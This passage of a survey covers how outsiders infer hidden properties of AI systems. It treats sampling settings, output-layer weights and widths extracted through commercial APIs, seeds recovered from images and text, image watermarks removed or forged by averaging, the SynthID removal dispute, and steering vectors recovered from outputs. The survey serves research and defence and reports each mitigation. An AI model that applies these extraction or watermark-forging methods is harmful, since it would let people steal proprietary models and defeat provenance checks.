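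The measurements support a public detector that answers only yes or no, limits queries and uses one of two keys. The risk that people will use it to remove watermarks is a poor reason to keep it closed, because ordinary paraphrasing already removes them so well. There is a strong case for withholding p-values and token scores, which could help an attacker forge a watermark. But these conclusions come from one team's attacks on small open models, and nobody has published a similar test of a company's live detector.

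The EU code allows detectors to go beyond a yes or no and show what share of a document is AI-generated and where the AI's changes are, which brings their answers closer to token scores. It also requires signatories to make their detection systems work together by February 2, 2027. One permitted method is a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use. A signpost would reveal to everyone that the content is watermarked, so a provider that used one would give up undetectability even if the key stayed secret.

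## Decoding settings and output layers recovered from commercial APIs

No secret key protects decoding settings such as temperature, top-k and top-p. In 2023, two research groups showed how to estimate these settings from a model's text. In 2024, two more groups found that they could recover part of the model itself from APIs that also returned token probabilities.

### Words that never appear

Top-k and top-p sampling (the latter also called nucleus sampling) both discard the less likely words before the sampler makes its draw. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities for the word after "The weather today was cold and":

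| Word | Model's probability | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| grey | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| windy | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| wet | 0.10 | 0 |
| bright | 0.05 | 0 |

With k = 3, the sampler drops "wet" and "bright" and rescales the other three words, whose original probabilities total 0.85. A top-p setting of 0.8 has the same effect here, because the first two words total only 0.70 and adding the third brings the total above 0.8.

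An observer can look for words that are missing or appear too often. A word with a probability of 1 per cent has about a 0.7 per cent chance (0.99^500) of being absent from 500 fair draws, so its absence suggests a cut-off. But one missing word is weak evidence if the observer has checked many. If they check twenty such words, there is about a 12 per cent chance that at least one will be missing by chance alone.

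Testing a second context shows whether the API uses top-k or top-p, because the number of allowed words stays constant under top-k but varies with the probabilities under top-p. If one word has a probability of 0.9, for example, top-k with k = 3 still allows three words, but top-p at 0.8 allows only that one.

Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, used contexts in which a model should choose fairly evenly among many words. They estimated k, the number of words the sampler allows, by counting how many different words the model produced. If the k words are equally likely, seeing them all takes about k(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) draws on average, which is 171 for k = 40. The researchers tested 100 random values of k between 1 and 500 on each of four open models. The estimate was within five of the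 true value in 71 to 81 per cent of cases but exactly right in at most 44 per cent. It was less accurate for k above about 300, which is higher than most applications use.

Top-p is harder to estimate because the observer has to know how much probability the remaining words had before truncation. Ippolito and colleagues took those probabilities from a reference model, and their estimates were worse when the reference model differed a lot from the model under test.

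The researchers also tested ChatGPT. When they repeatedly asked it to roll a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Language models don't choose numbers evenly, so the researchers used GPT-3's answers as the reference and estimated a top-p of 0.79, compared with the 0.70 they would have got by assuming every face was equally likely. Three other questions gave 0.74, 0.84 and 0.86, and the four estimates averaged 0.81.

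Nobody outside OpenAI could check that figure. The researchers collected only 115 to 500 answers per question, from two releases of ChatGPT. They also warn that a service that reuses stored answers or sends requests to several models could give a false impression of its sampling rule.

### Estimating the temperature

Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, covered more kinds of sampling rule, including combinations. Their estimate of the temperature compares two words. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06, so the ratio between them rises from 4 to 16. The temperature is the logarithm of the old ratio divided by the logarithm of the new one:

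T = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(q₁/q₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's own probabilities and q₁ and q₂ are the frequencies in its output. The formula gives ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.5. It still works when the provider also uses top-k or top-p, because rescaling multiplies both words' probabilities by the same number.

Once the observer has corrected for temperature, they can work out top-p from the words that appear too often. The probability of "overcast" rose from 0.40 to 0.47, so the sampler kept 0.40/0.47, or 0.85, of the total probability. This is slightly more than the top-p setting of 0.8 because the sampler must keep or drop each word whole.

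In a test of 100 systems with randomly chosen sampling rules, Naseh and colleagues identified the type of rule every time. On GPT-3, with 10,000 answers per estimate, they measured temperatures of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 as 0.596, 0.701 and 0.795. Estimating k for top-k sampling took 1,000 queries when k was 40 and 8,000 when it was 100. This is many more than the formula for equally likely words suggests, because the least likely of the k words takes longest to appear. Combinations of top-k and top-p were the hardest to estimate. With k = 40 and p = 0.8, the estimates were 35 and 0.83.

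The most complicated case took about 400,000 short queries, which would have cost between $0.80 and $40 at 2023 prices, depending on the version of GPT-3. Naseh and colleagues compare this with choosing good settings by hand, where paying twenty people to judge 100 paragraphs for each of nine configurations would cost $63,000.

All these tests used systems that the researchers had set up themselves. They also assumed that the attacker knows the model's own probabilities for at least the two most likely tokens, either from the API or from a public copy of the same model. That was realistic in 2023, when many products were built on a few well-known models. The attacker needs these probabilities because text alone can't separate the effect of the temperature from that of the model. A model at a temperature of 0.5 produces the same distribution of text as another model whose scores are twice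 as large at a temperature of 1.

As a defence, Naseh and colleagues replaced a tenth of the tokens with random choices from among the likely ones. Their formula then estimated a true temperature of 0.8 as 0.92, while text quality fell only slightly on a standard measure. They did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about the added noise.

### Why the scores reveal the model's width

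Just before the sampler picks a token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies its internal state at that point, a list of d numbers called the hidden state, by its output layer, a table of weights with one row for each token and d columns. The number d, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA models, which had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the width ranged from 4,096 to 8,192.

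The next table shows a model with four tokens and a width of 2. Each score is the token's first weight times the first hidden number, plus its second weight times the second hidden number.

| Token | Weights | Prompt A: hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt B: hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt C: hidden state (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| grey | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| windy | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
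| wet | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the last three columns of scores. Each number in column C is twice the number in column A plus the number in column B. Any further prompt would also produce a weighted sum of columns A and B, which are independent of each other. The outsider can therefore conclude that the width is 2 without seeing the weights or hidden states. In a real model of width d, d independent columns are enough to build all the others.

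Real columns never match perfectly because of rounding errors, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data. The contributions drop sharply after the first d directions.

The same calculation recovers the output layer, but not uniquely. Doubling the first weight of every token and halving the first number in every hidden state would leave all the scores the same, so an outsider can learn the layer only up to changes that mix or rescale its columns.

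### Ada, babbage and GPT-3.5

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) were the first to extract precise information of this kind from commercial language models. They began by estimating the widths of six open models whose true widths were known. For five of them, the estimate was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

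Commercial APIs did not return a full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also let users encourage or block certain words by adding a number, called a "logit bias", to any token's score. This let the researchers raise unlikely tokens into the top five, read their log-probabilities and subtract the bias. Google's API for its PaLM-2 model was open to the same attack.

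With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

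The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. After correcting for the mixing of columns, they found that the typical error in a weight was less than 0.001, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised layer. They did not try to extract the full layer from the other three models, to keep the weights secure, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

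Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. From nearly 6,000 outputs, they found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would make the width look larger than it is. The measurement supports only a width of 4,600 to 4,650, and the preference for powers of two is a weak reason to lower it, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536.

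The output layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it has about 131 million weights, or 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it, although a model's width gives a rough idea of its size. They also saw no obvious way to recover the layer below.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) partly explains this limit using a very small artificial model. Of the 2,048 weights in one table just below the output layer, 1,792 could take other values without changing any output, because no input used them. No number of queries could recover these weights. Whether the same is true of most weights in a full-sized model is unknown.

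### What providers changed, and what APIs return now

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers say the changes prevent the attack or make it more expensive, but they don't describe each change. They had suggested, among other defences, stopping customers from using a logit bias and viewing log-probabilities in the same request, since the combination made the attack ten times cheaper. OpenAI had already removed a similar combination in 2023, which had let users see log-probabilities for every token of their own prompt.

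An attacker can still recover a model's scores when an API hides log-probabilities, provided the API lets users set a logit bias. The attacker adjusts the bias until a different token comes out on top, and the size of the adjustment reveals the difference between the two tokens' scores. Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per score with their best method of this kind, compared with a quarter of a query when they could see log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on this extra cost. They estimated that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, hiding log-probabilities would raise the cost of recovering the space of possible outputs from about $500 to $16,000. An attacker pays this only once per model and, using that space, can then calculate all 100,000 scores for a new prompt from about 4,000 of them.

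Other defences change the model's output. A provider can add random noise to the scores. In Khilar's small model, this hid the weights much better than the width, which could still be recovered even when the noise was as large as the scores. Carlini and colleagues also suggested adding false dimensions. They made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024 without noticeably changing its predictions.

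Since then, providers have mostly stopped returning probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still returned them, and only for a handful of models. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, June 2026) described such access as increasingly rare. Customers of most commercial models therefore see only text, and the 2024 attacks don't work on text alone. Without probabilities from the API, the temperature formula needs a public copy of the same model, which is rarely available for the leading closed models. Estimating k by counting distinct words still needs only text.

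The 2026 paper by Finlayson and colleagues also shows that an API can leak information about the output layer even if it returns only a ranking of tokens from most to least likely, without probabilities. If two tokens tend to rise and fall together in the rankings across many prompts, their weights are probably similar, and enough of these correlations can be used to approximate the whole layer. The proof assumes that hidden states follow a bell-shaped distribution and that every token's score varies by the same amount. On a small open model, Pythia 70M, the first assumption held only roughly and the second held well for most tokens. The method recovered the layer only approximately.

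If an API lets users ban tokens, they can recover its token ranking even when the API doesn't list it, by banning the top choice, seeing what replaces it, and repeating. Carlini and colleagues had recommended a list of banned tokens as a safer replacement for the logit bias. The list blocks their attack but still leaks the ranking, though more slowly. Finlayson and colleagues found that a provider can close this leak by revealing only the top of the ranking. For Pythia 70M, a list of fewer than about 16,000 of its 50,304 tokens was too short to give a useful copy of the output layer.

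### Signatures that nobody designed

The limits on a model's scores can also identify the model. In the small example, an outsider can reject any output claimed to come from the model if its score for "windy" is not the sum of its scores for "overcast" and "grey". Unlike a watermark, this signature is present without the provider adding it. But an outsider who recovers the output space can easily imitate the signature by producing new scores that fit that space.

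Finlayson and colleagues (2025) describe a signature that is harder to imitate. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before they compute the scores. If the hidden state had only two numbers, all hidden states would lie on a circle, and the output layer would stretch that circle into an ellipse. In a real model the ellipse has thousands of dimensions, and every list of scores the model produces lies on it. When the researchers compared outputs from several open models, each output was closest to its own model's ellipse by several orders of magnitude, even after they had adjusted it to fit another model's output space.

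To forge such an output by any known method, an attacker first has to work out the whole ellipse. This takes about d²/2 outputs, where d is the model's width, whereas finding the width takes only slightly more than d. For babbage-002, the attacker would need 1.2 million outputs, which would cost $1,056 at September 2025 prices. For a model with a width of 8,192 and prices like those of GPT-4 Turbo, the attacker would need 34 million outputs, at a cost of more than $16 million. Computing the ellipse from these outputs is an even greater obstacle, because the running time grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate to thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, although they tested the method only up to a width of 256.

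This protection depends on how long the known method takes, and nobody has proved that a faster one doesn't exist. Rankings have a stronger guarantee. A table with seven tokens and a width of 3 can produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders, and in a model of realistic size the share is vanishingly small. The 2026 paper proves that finding a table of weights to match a given set of rankings is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. In a small trial, three of five attempts produced a table that matched 48 rankings, but none of these tables could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original. However, the proof covers only the worst case, and cryptography needs problems that are hard on average.

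Both signatures require more than the generated text, so they are of little use to someone who has only a chatbot's answer. They are also fragile. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the altered model could not produce any of the full rankings the researchers tested.

### Learning a whole model from its answers

Limited dimensions can make part of a model easy to recover, as with the output layer. Separate theoretical work addresses whether a similar property could let an outsider copy a model's entire behaviour, including any temperature or cut-off the provider applies. The theorems measure difficulty by the number of queries, and they guarantee a working copy but not the original weights.

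They apply to "low-rank" models. A model's probabilities can be arranged in a table with a column for every possible beginning of a text and a row for every possible continuation. Each cell gives the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The model has rank S if S columns are enough to build all the others, as two columns were in the small example.

The standard case is a hidden Markov model, an early type of language model that moves at random among a fixed number of hidden states and emits a word from each. Suppose it has two states, "fine" and "stormy". The beginning of a text affects what follows only through the probability that the model is now in each state. If a beginning makes "stormy" 70 per cent likely, the probability of any continuation is 0.7 times its probability from "stormy" plus 0.3 times its probability from "fine". The table therefore has rank at most 2,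 however many texts it covers.

Even these simple models can be hard to learn from random samples. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* that a hidden Markov model can encode learning parity with noise, the problem behind the pseudorandom codes. An observer who only reads published outputs may therefore have no efficient way to learn the rule, even if those outputs contain enough information to determine it.

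Being able to choose how each text begins helps an observer a great deal. Kakade and colleagues prove that a learner who can ask for the exact probability of any continuation can efficiently learn every low-rank model with a two-symbol alphabet. If the learner instead receives one random continuation per query, as a chatbot user does, their method also requires a condition they call high "fidelity". The known hard examples meet this condition, but some hidden Markov models don't.

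*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) removed the condition. Its learner builds a copy of the model by repeatedly choosing a beginning and receiving a random continuation. The number of queries and the running time grow only as a fixed power of the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and 1/η, where η is the permitted error. With probability at least 1 − η, the probability that the copy assigns to any set of texts is within η of the original's. The main difficulty was that small errors could grow exponentially as the copy generated successive words, which Liu and Moitra solved with a correction at every step. The finished copy can generate any amount of text without further queries.

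Liu and Moitra present this as a simplified setting, not an attack on real chatbots. The learner must be able to continue any text from any point, but a chat service may add its own instructions and refuse some requests. A query count that grows as a "fixed power" can still be impossibly large when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There is also no reason to expect a modern model to have low rank in this sense. Its output layer limits the scores for the next token, but the theorem needs a limit on the probabilities of whole continuations, and turning scores into probabilities can destroy the low-rank pattern.

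Newer work therefore looks for the pattern in the scores. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of scores for many combinations of prompts and responses, and found that the tables have approximately low rank in a wide range of modern models. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) derives a learning guarantee from this property. Its assumption fits real models better than Liu and Moitra's, but these results concern scores, which most commercial APIs no longer return.

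The theorems are consistent with the proofs that some watermarks are undetectable. A model that chose its words by applying a pseudorandom function to a long, unpredictable context couldn't have low rank, because otherwise Liu and Moitra's method would predict choices that no efficient method can predict. But if a model and its watermark both depended on only the last h tokens, the rank could not exceed the number of possible contexts. That number grows exponentially with h, so the guarantee of efficient learning is useful for h = 1, but by h = 4 it has almost no practical value.

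## Image generators: recovered seeds and repeated watermark patterns

If a secret has few enough possible values, an outsider can try them all. The proofs about undetectable watermarks rely on long keys to rule this out, but several popular image generators have used seeds short enough to search in a few hours.

### How noise becomes a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to real pictures over many steps, and the model learns to predict that noise. Each step multiplies every number in the picture by √α and adds noise with variance 1 − α. If α is always 0.99, the original picture falls to 0.7 per cent of its strength after 1,000 steps.

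To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, does this on a compressed version of the picture, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

A pseudorandom generator produces the starting noise from a single number, the seed. The same model, settings, prompt and seed give the same picture, so people can reuse a seed to keep the composition while they adjust the prompt. Unlike a watermark key, a seed is normally used for one picture, and finding it reveals nothing about the next one.

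### Searching four billion seeds

Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, found two faults in popular software for running image generators. The reference software for Stable Diffusion 3.5 picked its seed from only about 100,000 numbers. Other programs accepted longer seeds but generated the starting noise on the computer's main processor, where the PyTorch library uses only the last 32 bits of the seed. Seeds 5 and 4,294,967,301 therefore produce identical noise, and only 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) different starting noise patterns are possible.

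The researchers' search compares the finished picture, in compressed form, with the noise from each candidate seed. The resemblance can be faint, but the compressed form of a 512 by 512 pixel picture has 65,536 numbers to compare. With a wrong seed, the correlation typically differs from zero by 1/√65,536, or about 0.004. The highest correlation among 4.3 billion wrong seeds should be only about 0.024, so the search can identify the right seed if its correlation is clearly higher than that.

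| Images | Number tested | Candidate seeds per image | Correct seed found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the researchers | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| From CivitAI | 895 | 100,001 | 95% |
| From CivitAI, known to have vulnerable seeds | 50 | 2^32 | 100% |

People share generated images on the website CivitAI, often with their seeds, so the researchers could check the seeds they recovered. The full search took about 140 minutes per image on two server processors.

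The paper's abstract says that about 95 per cent of the seeds can be found in 140 minutes each, but no single experiment showed this. The test with 895 images compared each correct seed with only 100,000 others. The researchers separately found that 95 per cent of those images had seeds that effectively fitted into 32 bits. They ran the full search on only 50 images, all chosen because their noise came from the vulnerable generator. All 50 searches succeeded, but a sample of that size is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.

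The attacker also has to know the model, its settings and how the software generates noise. That is realistic for open models, but the study did not test closed commercial services. Mächtle and colleagues suspect that most of their failures came from images that users had edited or made with a different random number generator.

### From the seed to the prompt

People sell good prompts online. Someone who wants to copy one can guess the prompt, generate a picture and compare it with the original one. But changing the seed usually alters the picture more than changing a style term. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the median difference between the compressed pictures was about 1 after changing the seed and about 0.25 after changing one style term. If the copier uses the original picture's seed, the differences come mostly from the prompt.

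Mächtle and colleagues built a program that uses the recovered seed to search for style terms. They tested it on 100 images with a measure of visual similarity, where higher scores are better. When they gave the program the picture's subject, its prompts scored 0.52, compared with 0.47 for the best earlier method. When it had to infer the subject too, it scored 0.40 against 0.37.

The program finds a prompt that produces a similar-looking image, but not necessarily the original wording. One earlier method came closer to the original prompt's meaning. The paper calls the correct seed essential, but repeating the search on 50 prompts with a wrong seed lowered the scores by an average of only 5 per cent.

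The remedy is a longer seed and a generator that uses all of it. Each extra bit doubles the search time, so finding a 64-bit seed at the same speed would take about a million years. Mächtle and colleagues recommend a 256-bit seed and a cryptographic generator. This makes producing the noise about eight times slower, but that step accounts for at most 0.037 per cent of the total generation time. Encrypting the output of a generator with a 32-bit seed doesn't help, because there are still only 2^32 possible results.

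Longer seeds can't protect images that are already public. When the paper appeared, Hugging Face, which maintains one of the affected libraries, had acknowledged the problem but planned no immediate change.

### Recovering the seed behind a text

In June 2026, Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, from the same group in Lübeck, showed in *Steganography Without Modification* that a similar search works on text. They present it as a way to send a hidden message, which the sender encodes in the choice of seed. The search can also find a seed that nobody meant to reveal.

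Someone with the same model and prompt can work out which range between 0 and 1 corresponded to each token in the text, then discard every seed whose random numbers fall outside those ranges. A nearly certain token eliminates almost no seeds, but a token with a probability of one half eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so 32 such tokens would reduce 4.3 billion candidates to about one.

When they knew the prompt, the researchers recovered the seeds for 84.5 per cent of 750 texts from six open models. They succeeded with 96 to 97 per cent of news stories but only 57 per cent of code, which contains many predictable tokens.

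Without the prompt, the stretches are only approximate, so the search looks for the seed that matches most often. At a temperature of 1.1, the search almost never worked with 100 tokens, but with 600 to 800 it found every seed for most combinations of model and type of text. Each setting was tested on only about ten texts per type. In a separate test with a smaller pool of seeds, the search succeeded 42 to 46 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and always failed at 0.1.

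Hiding the prompt therefore offers little protection for a 32-bit seed. But someone searching for the seed still needs the complete, unaltered text, the sampling settings and the model's token probabilities. The main tests used llama.cpp, a program for running open models on ordinary computers. No published study appears to have recovered a seed from a commercial chatbot, and few such chatbots still return probabilities. The same search could not find a 128-bit watermark key.

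### Patterns that survive averaging

A long key doesn't protect a watermark that adds the same pattern to every image. If someone averages n marked images, the pattern keeps its full strength, while the variation in their content shrinks from σ to

σ/√n

Suppose the pattern changes a pixel's brightness by 1 level and the content varies by 50 levels. Averaging 100 images reduces the variation to 5 levels, which still hides the pattern. Averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.5. Ordinary pictures don't average to a blank image, so the observer also needs unmarked images as a baseline.

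*Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (Yang, Ci and colleagues, 2024) tested this weakness on ten image watermarks and two audio watermarks. Some schemes add much the same pattern to every image, while others adapt the pattern to the content. Averaging exposed the patterns of five image watermarks of the first kind well enough to defeat their detectors. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

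| Watermark | What the detector had to do | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAWatermark | Tell marked from unmarked images | 0.57 |
| Tree-Ring | Tell marked from unmarked images | 0.24 |
| DwtDctSvd | Read the hidden bits | 0.57 |
| Gaussian Shading | Read the hidden bits | 0.56 |
| RoSteALS | Read the hidden bits | 0.24 |

Scores well below 0.5 mean that the attack partly reversed the signal instead of erasing it. The image watermarks that adapt to the content, including Stable Signature, RivaGAN and HiDDeN, kept scores above 0.95 once the researchers had averaged enough images.

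Tree-Ring hides a ring-shaped pattern in the starting noise of a diffusion model. Yang and colleagues found that this leaves nearly the same faint ripple in every finished image. Using this ripple, they could both remove the watermark and forge it. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent identified every forged image as watermarked, even when the ripple had been extracted from only five images.

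Gaussian Shading also changes how the starting noise is chosen but preserves the noise's overall distribution. Averaging many watermarked images still revealed a strong pattern. The two-word text example has the same weakness when someone repeats the question. Image watermarks built on pseudorandom codes avoid a fixed pattern by drawing a new codeword for each image.

Using several patterns helps, because each one is weaker in the average. When the researchers mixed images carrying three different Tree-Ring patterns, the detector's score after the attack rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7, still well short of its perfect score before the attack. The study covers only attacks based on averaging, so the schemes that resisted them could still be vulnerable to an attacker who trains a neural network on marked images.

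### What Google's image watermark should withstand

Google's SynthID-Image, unlike SynthID-Text, adds its mark after the model has generated its output. One neural network, the encoder, changes the pixels slightly, and another, the decoder, detects the change. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way by October 2025.

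Gowal and colleagues' threat model covers attackers who want to remove or forge the watermark, change the information it carries, copy the networks or extract secret keys. Attackers may have access to only a public interface or to the networks themselves. Pairs of images with and without the watermark make an attack much easier. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and mainly aim to make attacks through the public interface too expensive on a large scale.

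Several of their defences are relevant to averaging. They train the encoder to tie each mark to its image, so a mark taken from one image is unlikely to work on another. They recommend some randomness so that similar images get different marks, but recommend using exactly the same mark if someone generates the same image twice. They also say a provider can leave nearly uniform images unmarked, but not whether Google does.

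### The April 2026 dispute

Weatherbed reported in The Verge on April 14, 2026 (*Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*) that a software developer claimed to have worked out how Google's AI watermark works. The developer said he or she could strip the watermark from images and insert it into others, using information from 200 Gemini images and no inside access.

The evidence consisted of published code, a written account, a coloured pattern extracted from almost blank images, and an example picture before and after treatment. The developer admitted that he or she could not delete the mark completely and could only interfere with the decoder until it failed to detect the mark.

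A Google spokesperson denied the claim, telling The Verge, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." In the statement Weatherbed quotes, Google did not address whether the pattern was real, whether the tool sometimes worked or whether it could forge a mark. Weatherbed, who had not tried the tool, concluded that SynthID did not appear to have been cracked in a way that would let anyone remove or add the mark.

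Both sides may have been partly right. If the encoder adapts each mark to its image, almost blank images will get similar marks because their content is similar. A pattern extracted from them could be a genuine SynthID mark but be little help in working out the mark in a street photograph.

A blind test on ordinary pictures would have settled most of the dispute. An independent tester could have run some watermarked pictures through the tool, made random changes of the same size to others, and had Google's detector check them all. Without the second group for comparison, a successful removal might show only that the tool had damaged the picture.

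Forging the watermark would have been better evidence that the developer had found the real pattern, because random changes rarely create a watermark. If a detector flags one unmarked photograph in 1,000, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of flagging three or more out of 20. The Verge's article reports no test of either kind.

### Checking such claims now

Outsiders can now run small tests. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, people can check images in Gemini, Search and Chrome. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* that Google fully released the detector on October 7.

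The public checker has not always been reliable. In July, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that when users uploaded another file to the same chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first one. Google said on July 16 that it had fixed the problem. Until then, anyone who checked a picture before and after treatment in the same chat could have got the same answer twice, even if the treatment had removed the mark.

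*MarkNull* (August 2026) used Gemini's checker to test watermark removal on 20 images. It reports that the watermark withstood one type of attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. This is evidence that people can remove the mark, but not that anyone has recovered its pattern.

The invisible mark, SynthID, has also become more important. Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, reports that Google has let users remove the visible watermark from AI content since August. Other companies are adopting SynthID. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) found it in 36 of 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the earliest shared on April 25, and in none of 200 real images.

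If someone extracts a usable pattern, Google can quickly update the decoder but cannot change the watermarks on images already in circulation. Gowal and colleagues therefore consider it more important to prevent attacks that only a change to the encoder can stop. As with text watermarks, replacing the watermark would not stop people from forging the old one.

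## Steering vectors, hidden prompts and unannounced model changes

A seed or a watermark key determines which of the likely words a model writes. A steering vector acts earlier, inside the model, and changes how likely each word is. Adding a hidden instruction or swapping the model for another also changes these probabilities. As with decoding settings, no secret key protects these changes.

### Adding a direction to a model's activations

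As a model processes text, each layer passes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, to the next. To steer the model, the software adds a fixed list v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations h at one or more layers:

h → h + α·v

The remaining layers then run as usual on the shifted activations. Developers often find v by running the model on two sets of prompts, such as formal and informal ones, and taking the average difference between their activations.

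The best-known public example of steering was available for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic had found a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge (*Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). When Anthropic increased that combination's activation, the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic stressed that it had not added a hidden prompt or trained the model further. Users could not have confirmed this from the replies, because a hidden instruction to keep mentioning the bridge might have produced much the same text.

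### Different causes, similar text

Suppose a model has only two internal numbers and its later layers use only their sum. Adding 2 to the first number, 2 to the second, or 1 to each then has the same effect. Someone who sees the outputs can work out that the sum rose by 2, but not which steering vector raised it.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) extend this argument to real models. For weak steering, the change in the token scores is approximately α·J·v, where J is a table of how strongly each score responds to each internal number. If a direction v₀ has no effect on the scores (J·v₀ = 0), then v and v + v₀ give the same output, so infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour.

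The proof assumes J is the same for every prompt. In practice J varies, and a direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, so an observer with many different prompts could rule out more candidates.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added a random perpendicular direction to each vector and had automatic classifiers rate the resulting text. The average effect size was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and by convention anything below 0.2 is negligible. They also compared two methods of extracting a vector for the same trait. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the effect sizes stayed below 0.27.

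But the classifiers measured only one trait at a time. The added direction changed the raw token scores 54 to 105 per cent as much as the steering vector itself did. Venkatesh and Kurapath count this as further evidence of equivalence, because a random vector changed the scores even more. For an outsider, the result means that two vectors with the same effect on formality can still produce measurably different text.

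### Recovering a vector from random numbers

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) made what appears to be the most direct published attempt to infer a steering vector from outputs. They trained vectors that made four open models favour a certain animal or a certain sentence, such as "AI is superior to humans". They then had the steered models write lists of random three-digit numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else.

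Steering slightly changes the probability of every token, including digits. Someone with a copy of the unsteered model can therefore search for the vector that makes the observed numbers most likely. Morgulis and Hewitt did this with 10,000 replies of at most 100 tokens each, without using the original vector in the search.

For the nine animals, the average cosine similarity between the recovered and original vectors ranged from 0.52 on Llama 3.2 3B to 0.75 on DeepSeek 7B. Two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Similarity varied more for sentences. On Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.97 for the sentence about AI but 0.16 for one about hopelessness. The researchers also applied each recovered vector while the model answered neutral questions, then asked GPT-4o to guess the hidden preference from the answers. For DeepSeek,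 GPT-4o's guesses got full marks for eight of the nine animals.

These results are consistent with the argument that many vectors fit the same outputs. The original vector and the recovered one both came from a search that started near zero. Such a search tends to move little in directions that don't affect the output, so both vectors probably had only small components in those directions. If a provider's vector had a large component with no effect on the output, the search could not recover that component, but an outsider wouldn't need it to imitate the behaviour.

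The method requires a copy of the base model and the ability to change its activations, which outsiders don't have for a closed model such as Claude 3 Sonnet. It also assumes that the provider added one fixed direction across consecutive layers. In preliminary experiments, Morgulis and Hewitt could not use it to recover a preference set by a hidden prompt. Nobody appears to have published a steering vector recovered from a commercial chatbot's text.

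### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

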